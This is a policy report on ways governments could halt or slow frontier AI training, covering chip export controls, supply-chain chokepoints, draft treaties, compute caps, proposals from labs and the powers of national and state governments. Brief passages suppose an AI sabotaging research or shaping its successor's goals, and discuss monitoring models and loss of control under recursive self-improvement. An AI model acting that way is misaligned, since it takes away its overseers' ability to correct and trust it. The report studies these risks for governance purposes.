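The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre starts renting to Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence even though the original export was legal (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Some operators that were already renting to them above the limit need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to guidance described in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

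To make smuggling harder, BIS now also requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

The US curbs have some large gaps. Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to deal with this. Data centres need no licence for commercial recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one technology company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. BIS would have to check whether ByteDance was using the chips in DayOne's data centres to recommend videos or to train its Doubao models.

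BIS may also face a legal challenge. It earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered rentals.

BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule isn't an outright ban, but it has still had effects. Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was due in November and may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic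 chips*, but Chinese factories can't make enough chips to meet demand.

ChinaTalk modelled how long the rule would delay China in reaching a given amount of frontier compute. Each 10 per cent of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The result depends heavily on how many licences BIS grants and how well it enforces the rule. The delay in capability would probably be shorter than the delay in compute.

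The United States has claimed authority over what a Malaysian data centre does for a Chinese customer, on the grounds that the chips contain American technology. But the licence requirement doesn't depend on the size of a training run, and it doesn't restrict what American developers train.

### The supply chain behind the chips

Governments could also act before the chips reach a data centre. Each stage of chip production depends on a few companies, so this approach appeals to people who want to limit chips instead of training runs, including supporters of a proposal to stop making chips that can train large models.

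| Stage | Main companies | Governments with direct authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom, Amazon; Huawei | United States; China for Huawei |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC; Samsung | Taiwan; South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States for Micron |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Optics for those machines | Zeiss | Germany |

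An American order to Nvidia, AMD, Google, Broadcom and Amazon would stop sales of nearly all the most powerful AI chips outside China. Broadcom helps Google turn its TPU designs into finished chips and supplies them. The designers can also stop sales without an order. Nvidia says it is "no longer shipping" its H200 chip to China, although the American government had approved some sales, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

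Huawei is the main AI chip supplier that an American order couldn't stop. In 2025 it overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. But Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only around 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. A halt on chip production would cover both countries only if China restricted Huawei.

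Nvidia and Google depend on TSMC in Taiwan to make their chips, so the Taiwanese government could cut off most of the world's new AI chips by itself. The United States already influences which customers TSMC can serve. Under the November rule, a foundry needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the designer as "approved" or "authorized", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). ChinaTalk cites a report that TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi.

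AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. The two largest makers are South Korean. Epoch identifies a shortage of this memory as the main obstacle to Huawei's expansion. In December 2024 BIS put export controls on high-bandwidth memory and on more types of chipmaking equipment. It also used "foreign direct product" rules to extend its authority to more goods made outside the United States, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). These rules can cover a foreign product if its maker used certain American technology or equipment.

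ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Zeiss supplies their mirrors and other optics. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have already restricted exports of chipmaking technology to China, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. The Netherlands could stop ASML from selling the machines to anyone, and Germany could stop Zeiss from supplying the optics. Neither step would have much effect in the short run, because TSMC and Samsung could keep using the machines they have.

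Some of these governments already coordinate on supply chains. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and economic pressure, according to VOA (2026). Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany did not sign.

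## What the proposals would forbid

People who want to halt or slow frontier AI disagree about what to limit. Some would cap a model's capability or the compute used to train it. Others would restrict what companies do with their chips, or which chips factories can make. In November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed their own ways to slow development without stopping it.

### Ceilings based on GPT-4 and on human ability

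The best-known call for a halt came in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, called on all AI labs to pause training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it, according to the science magazine Nautilus. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the summary of a later Senate bill, quotes the letter as calling for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for a government moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly.

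The labs carried on despite the demand, which did not specify how to measure a model's power. If power means training compute, the ceiling was above 10^25 FLOP, because GPT-4 was the first model known to have taken more than that. DeepSeek could then have trained V3.2, which took less than half of 10^25 FLOP. But V3.2 is far more capable than GPT-4, so it would break the ceiling if power means capability.

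In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement proposing a much higher limit. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies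 would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describe the ban differently in two documents. In their short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it applies to any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it applies to systems that exceed human performance across most domains. A model that only matched people at most tasks would be banned under the summary's wording but not the press release's. Both versions also ban systems capable of disempowering humanity, whatever else they can do.

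Neither document gives a compute figure for the "advanced" development that the bill would pause, so a company couldn't tell from them whether it would have to cancel a planned training run.

### A fixed cap on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty that would ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk.

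A cap of 10^24 FLOP is very low by today's standards. About 290 H100s could perform that much computation in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, for roughly $1.4 million at the prices OpenAI paid in 2025. The paper puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10^24, so the cap would have stopped both.

Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They also expect training methods to improve before any treaty takes effect, so that 10^24 FLOP will produce a better model than it does now. They call their numbers best guesses, which negotiators could change.

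The treaty depends on governments knowing where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. The treaty's members would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

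A cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would take a long time to break the ban. With 16 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, reaching the cap would take:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

The same cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. The chip rule is therefore much better at preventing secret runs above the ban threshold than at catching unapproved medium-sized runs.

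The draft also restricts research, which is probably its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that initially required 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The treaty would therefore ban work on more efficient general-purpose AI, along with research that would make verification harder. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, so governments could check compliance partly by interviewing them. Approved training runs could use only known methods, perhaps from a published list.

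The United States and China would lead the agreement through a joint executive council and try to bring in every other country. The authors estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which fits the published lags of three to seven months. If only those two countries stopped, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Members would use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and could go further to disrupt a project that was close to superintelligence.

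The halt would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. One condition for lifting it might be that a research field had been solving alignment problems successfully for years. In the meantime, people could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, and that governments could abuse the monitoring. The timing may be a bigger problem, because the draft mainly restricts training. Scher and colleagues write that if a model that can substantially automate AI research already exists, governments would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures. In November 2026 METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic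 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If that speedup counts as substantial automation, the cap on training would no longer be enough by Scher and colleagues' reasoning.

### Limits on how companies use their chips

A government could also let companies keep their chips but regulate how they use them. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe four ways the American government could do this. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of how AI might develop. They spent "the better part of a week" on the proposals and call them tentative.

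The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference for outside customers. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap until there are rules that allow training to resume.

One such rule would set minimum shares for how a company uses its compute. It might require at least 70 per cent for inference for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety work, which leaves 5 per cent for everything else. Outside auditors would check the split. They could easily get into arguments about whether a project was really safety work, so instead of having them decide, the proposal would make the company publish all the code and outputs from the 25 per cent, with limited exceptions. If the company used that compute to make its models more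 capable, its competitors would get the results too. The government would also measure capabilities, for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the shares.

Five per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would have been about 87,000 H100e, three times what a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP requires. SpaceXAI had the smallest fleet of the five leading American developers, and 5 per cent of it would have been about 31,000 H100e, just enough for such a run. Either company would have had to give up most other experiments to do such a run. But OpenAI's fleet has been quadrupling every year, and at that pace its 5 per cent would too, unless the government reduced the shares.

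Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could restrict which models companies use for AI research and development. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, perhaps with the capability limit rising over time. This would slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals to match its own. The rule wouldn't limit the size of any training run.

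The paper's ideal is a cap on risk, judged by independent assessors, such as a limit of less than 1 per cent existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) per company per month. A company could then advance when it had strong evidence of safety, and rivals would have a reason to agree on safer but less efficient methods. But someone has to estimate the risk, and the paper concedes that this leaves the system more exposed to an incompetent or malicious government. The example limit also seems far too high, because a 1 per cent risk every month adds up to about 11 per cent in a year.

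All four options would start with American companies and expand into an international agreement if possible. Lifland and colleagues argue that even a purely American slowdown would hold China back somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from and less advanced methods to steal.

### Limits on chips and buildings

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities in the United States, Britain and Canada published a working paper proposing what they call a "hardwired pause". Chip makers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Frontier training would stop for about ten years. Two of its authors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described the plan to Nautilus.

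An inference-only chip would restrict certain operations that training requires. It could run an existing model efficiently but would be impractical for training a new one, whether a person or an AI directed the training. The strictest version builds the weights of one approved model into the chip's circuits. Three of the authors write in Mint that such chips already exist but make little commercial sense while developers replace their models so often. A pause would keep the models on them useful for longer.

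Governments would also have to find and register the chips that companies already have, verify that nobody was training on them, and phase them out once there were enough inference-only replacements. Fithian acknowledges that the verification tools are still under development. A single exemption could let researchers use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work in internationally governed "scientific preserves".

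The authors think cheating on the necessary scale would be hard to hide. Fithian says that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate site in Texas and four to six months. If those chips were only as fast as H100s and ran at 40 per cent utilisation, the run would have used 4 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4's. The chips may well be faster. This is an outsider's guess, but one of the few public figures for any closed model of 2026.

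Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, reports the team's estimate that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. They are far from that today. Epoch's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or about 3 per cent of all the AI computing power sold by then. Governments might do much better with China's help. But even if they controlled 99.9 per cent of chips, the rest would be equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, and someone who gathered all of them in one place could do a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months.

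The full ten-year plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause once each can verify that the other is complying. Holliday thinks the United States could stop alone for a while, which might get China interested. The authors write in Mint that a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They also warn that existing frontier developers could become protected monopolists, because nobody could train a rival model.

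The LessWrong post *we need a hardware moratorium now* proposes a complete halt to making and selling new AI accelerators, the chips used for training. Its author argues that chip factories are hard to hide, unlike data centres, which are easy to hide.

Data-centre moratoriums limit construction. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from March 2026, would prohibit new AI data centres. The bill quotes both the 2023 letter and the superintelligence statement, so it was clearly motivated by worry about AI itself as well as about buildings. A ban on construction would not stop anyone from training in existing data centres, but it would make it harder for companies to keep increasing their compute, and that would matter more every year. Krueger, who wants an indefinite international pause, considers such a moratorium insufficient for this purpose and would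 limit the chips.

### Amodei's waiting period

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of an agreement, backed by a new international organisation, to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year, but it didn't suggest a rate.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Three would increase scrutiny through risk assessments, testing and auditing, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Of the other two, one would set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement, and one would pace the development of frontier AI more generally.

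The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable, according to The Straits Times. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait, but this is a reposted article and the other reports don't mention an extension. Anthropic's trial version lasts 14 days and exempts safety work.

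A developer could keep using all its chips during the wait. It could start training its next model immediately, as long as it used its staff and older models to design it. The rule is a shorter version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month limit, and it would slow a company only as much as its newest model was speeding up its research. According to METR, that speedup was already large at Anthropic.

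Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, so that states could go further. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law.

Enforcing the wait would be difficult. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that under Anthropic's version the company itself decides which work is exempt as safety research. The same researchers might use the same model for exempt and non-exempt work on the same day. Lifland and colleagues avoid this dispute for their safety share by requiring publication, but a waiting period has no equivalent check unless evaluators can see how staff use the model. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complains instead that Amodei doesn't explain who would control the regulators. He also thinks rules for the frontier labs would let the incumbents shut out competitors, according to Freedom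 Bunker.

### OpenAI's evolving limit

The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The proposed test for the first threshold is whether people can still monitor the model.

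The essay gives no number for any threshold. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

In an earlier, more detailed proposal on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss used in scaling laws, and lower values mean better predictions. On OpenAI's main test set, drawn from its internal code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematics problems. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

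The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues gives a rough idea of the compute this would take. If loss falls with compute to the power of 0.05, then going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes:

(0.76 ÷ 0.70)^(1/0.05) ≈ 5 times as much compute

Getting to 0.68 would take about nine times as much training compute. The exponent comes from much smaller models and different text, so these multiples could be well off. Better algorithms would also reduce them. But they suggest one large increase in training compute may be enough to reach the next range Pachocki is worried about.

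A perplexity limit would have a serious gap, because a company could comply with the limit in pre-training and still improve the model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. Pachocki himself notes that reasoning step by step before answering makes a model more capable but doesn't lower its perplexity. Developers also use different test sets, so they would need a common one before they could compare results.

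Pachocki wants developers to stay within the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One example would be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to Reuters, as cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. As far as the coverage shows, no other developer has publicly agreed to the plan.

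### Support for a pause that depends on others

In June 2026 Anthropic came closer to endorsing a halt than Amodei did in November. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warned that full recursive self-improvement could make humans more likely to lose control of AI. The company supported a pause if several well-resourced leading developers, based in more than one country, also stopped on the same terms (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). According to Scientific American, it also wanted a credible way to confirm that the others had slowed down, and mentioned treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model.

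Anthropic didn't name the labs or countries, or set a limit on training. On any natural reading, if one major developer refused to halt, none of the others would have to. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's position "a pledge that never has to be kept" for this reason. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down. The position is still more cautious than a flat refusal, because governments can offer the company a halt that also binds its rivals.

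In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not call for a halt, and they left the decision on when to use those tools for later.

The table sets out the terms of the proposals that contain an actual restriction.

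| Proposal | Forbidden act | Duration | Parties | Still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All key labs | Training weaker systems |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence; "advanced" AI development | Permanent ban; pause until a new agency has rules | Anyone under American law | Less advanced AI |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP; some research | Possibly decades | United States and China, then all countries | Existing models, narrow AI, approved smaller runs |
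| AI Futures compute shares | Using more than about 5% of compute for other work | No fixed end | American companies first | Any training that fits in the remaining share |
| AI Futures nine-month rule | Using newer models for AI research | Nine months per model | American companies first | Training runs of any size |
| Hardwired pause | Frontier training; making chips that can do it | About ten years | United States and China, ideally others | Inference chips, research preserves |
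| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 60–90 days per model | American frontier developers | Training runs of any size |
| OpenAI's evolving limit | Passing an agreed capability threshold | Until safeguards are sufficient | Frontier developers that agree | Development below the threshold |

### The argument over feasibility

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed it could do so safely.

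Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, replies that the first argument only works against a pause that leaves China out. He also thinks the American lead is large enough to make even the risk of such a pause manageable. He says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how the company would notice if it couldn't. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties.

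Krueger and his co-authors on the hardwired-pause proposal dispute that a pause is "infeasible". Krueger argues that AI development isn't a force of nature, because it depends on some of the most sophisticated devices ever made, which only a few companies can make. His co-authors conclude in Mint that a global pause is feasible and sustainable.

Governments could therefore enforce a pause if they wanted one. Amodei may mean that they won't want one, and his critics are less reassuring about that. Holliday told Nautilus that political willingness was possibly the hardest part of the plan, although he thinks it could change quickly if AI-enabled cyberattacks got much worse. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their treaty didn't exist.

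Even a perfectly enforceable pause might be undesirable if AI's benefits are large and developers can manage its risks. That depends on how dangerous the next models are, which verifying chips can't determine. In his essay, Amodei doesn't directly answer Mowshowitz's question about a pause that includes everyone. Anthropic's June condition suggests the company would accept one, but Amodei's use of the word "undesirable" suggests he might not.

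## What governments can order now and what they have said

No government in this section has a law that caps the size of a training run. Several have laws that identify frontier developers by training compute, and the European Union can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has asked for a halt.

### No federal limit in the United States

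Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI and that the states are legislating instead. A company needs no federal permission to train a model of any size in the United States.

An executive order of October 2023 came closest to setting a federal threshold. In it, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national security, to make developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, though they could still go ahead with them. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A president could try to stop a run with emergency powers, but it is unclear whether the courts would allow it.

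On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not for the far more capable systems that campaigners want to ban.) According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of the reported terms limits training. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

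The signatories are the five developers with the largest known chip fleets and the company that designs most of the chips. If the administration wanted a voluntary halt, it would already have the most important American companies in one agreement. Microsoft, Amazon and the start-ups are not signatories, although Microsoft and Amazon both train their own models.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the limit by moving compute out of pre-training. Developers have extra duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar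 year.

SpaceXAI clearly passes the compute test of 10^26 FLOP with Grok 3 and Grok 4. Public estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic fall on both sides of that threshold. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for outsiders than for applying the law, since each developer knows its own total. Almost every company that could afford to keep scaling would also meet the revenue test. A company such as Safe Superintelligence might not, because it could raise enough money for a run above the compute threshold before it sold anything. It would then be a frontier developer with the lighter set of duties.

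SB 53 gives California no power to cancel a run or block a release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 1 per cent of the likely cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP. A large developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its own published framework. If a company promises in its framework to stop training when a model reaches some level of danger, the state can penalise it for carrying on. But the company writes the framework itself, and can revise it if it publishes its reasons.

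New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same compute and revenue tests. The legislature first passed a stronger version that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. Neither version restricted training. Illinois also has a frontier AI measure, SB 315, but we could not confirm its compute or revenue tests.

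The Trump administration has tried to get rid of state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and cut some broadband funding for states whose laws it considers "onerous". The Federal Trade Commission then proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some of these laws. None of these measures is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override a state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

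A state could therefore try to pass its own halt. California would be the obvious place, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. The companies would probably sue, arguing that one state can't regulate training in data centres across the country, and they could move training elsewhere while the case went on.

### The new Congress

The most advanced federal bill would copy the states' compute test. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new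 version that would let stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would also make developers disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. These accounts of the bill mention no power for an agency to stop a training run.

Some politicians want to go further. The Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari wrote in November that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. She was reposting an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had warned about losing control of much more capable systems. William Lawrence, a newly elected Democrat from Michigan, campaigned for a pause on AI development. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for a narrower government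 power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes interest from both parties in proposals ranging from compulsory kill switches to bans on superintelligence.

Voters seem to have given governments some reason to act. In one exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Those measures limit buildings, though, and people may have voted for them because of electricity bills.

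The Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, which isn't enough to pass a halt over Trump's objections. A bill would need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so at least 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat.

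### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that level, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

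The Act counts pre-training, fine-tuning, the generation of synthetic data and other work meant to improve the model before release toward the total. This settles the question Epoch left open about large models that generate training data for smaller ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pre-training alone fell just short of the threshold, therefore probably falls under the presumption if DeepSeek places it on the EU market.

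Developers of such models must test them, reduce the systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also order the developer to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Fines go up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that sustained Anthropic's recent annual revenue rate of about $65 billion for a full year could be fined almost $2 billion. That is far more than California can fine a developer, but about a fifth of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a quarter.

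The Act covers any developer that offers a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, but it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If the Commission ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model, Europeans would lose access to it, but OpenAI could keep training the next one in Texas. DeepSeek could do the same in Hangzhou. Even Mistral, which trains in European data centres, could keep training after such an order, though it would have more to lose from being shut out of its home market.

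The Commission's guidance treats a model's life as beginning with the main pre-training run. A developer that plans to sell in the EU should therefore start assessing risks then, though this does not mean it needs permission to train.

A voluntary code of practice goes a little further than the Act on this point. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to going ahead with a model's development or release only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and some smaller companies had signed the whole code. xAI, now SpaceXAI, had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer had signed. Companies that didn't sign still have to comply with the Act, but they can choose how.

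We found no call from the Commission for a halt on training.

### China

China regulates the content AI services provide to the public. Its main rules, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to people in mainland China. If the service can influence public opinion, the provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. The measures also forbid some content, including anything that undermines state power. Separate rules require labels on AI-generated material.

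We found no compute threshold in these rules. They cover a small chatbot with a public following, but explicitly exclude companies and institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in China. On paper, Moonshot could train a model ten times the size of Kimi K3 without telling anyone. The authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules, so their formal power, like the EU's, takes effect when a model reaches users.

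The informal powers are much greater. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering one of Nvidia's chips. The instruction was not based on any published law. The state also has stakes in some companies. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. In 2020 regulators stopped the stock market debut of Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba, two days before trading was to begin.

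Beijing can do this to its largest companies, so it could probably stop a training run with a few phone calls. It wouldn't need legislation, and foreigners might not find out quickly whether it had acted. Nothing suggests that Beijing has used this influence to limit the size of a run. Its known instructions on AI chips have been to buy fewer from Nvidia.

### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its extra safety duties, which require developers to identify and reduce risks over a model's lifetime, apply to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that also meet other criteria, such as using the most advanced techniques. No Korean model is known to come near that much compute, so for now only foreign developers can meet the threshold. The science minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million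 won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The government is also putting public money into larger Korean models, so it is plainly trying to speed up its own developers.

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' cooperation and can't block their release, so a British halt would need new legislation. The government's 7 September update on AI policy listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. A halt could affect Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, which all have AI staff in London.

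The table compares what each government can do under the rules described above.

| Jurisdiction | Developers singled out | Power to stop training | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | None | None in any AI law; emergency powers untested | None in any AI law |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | No | No |
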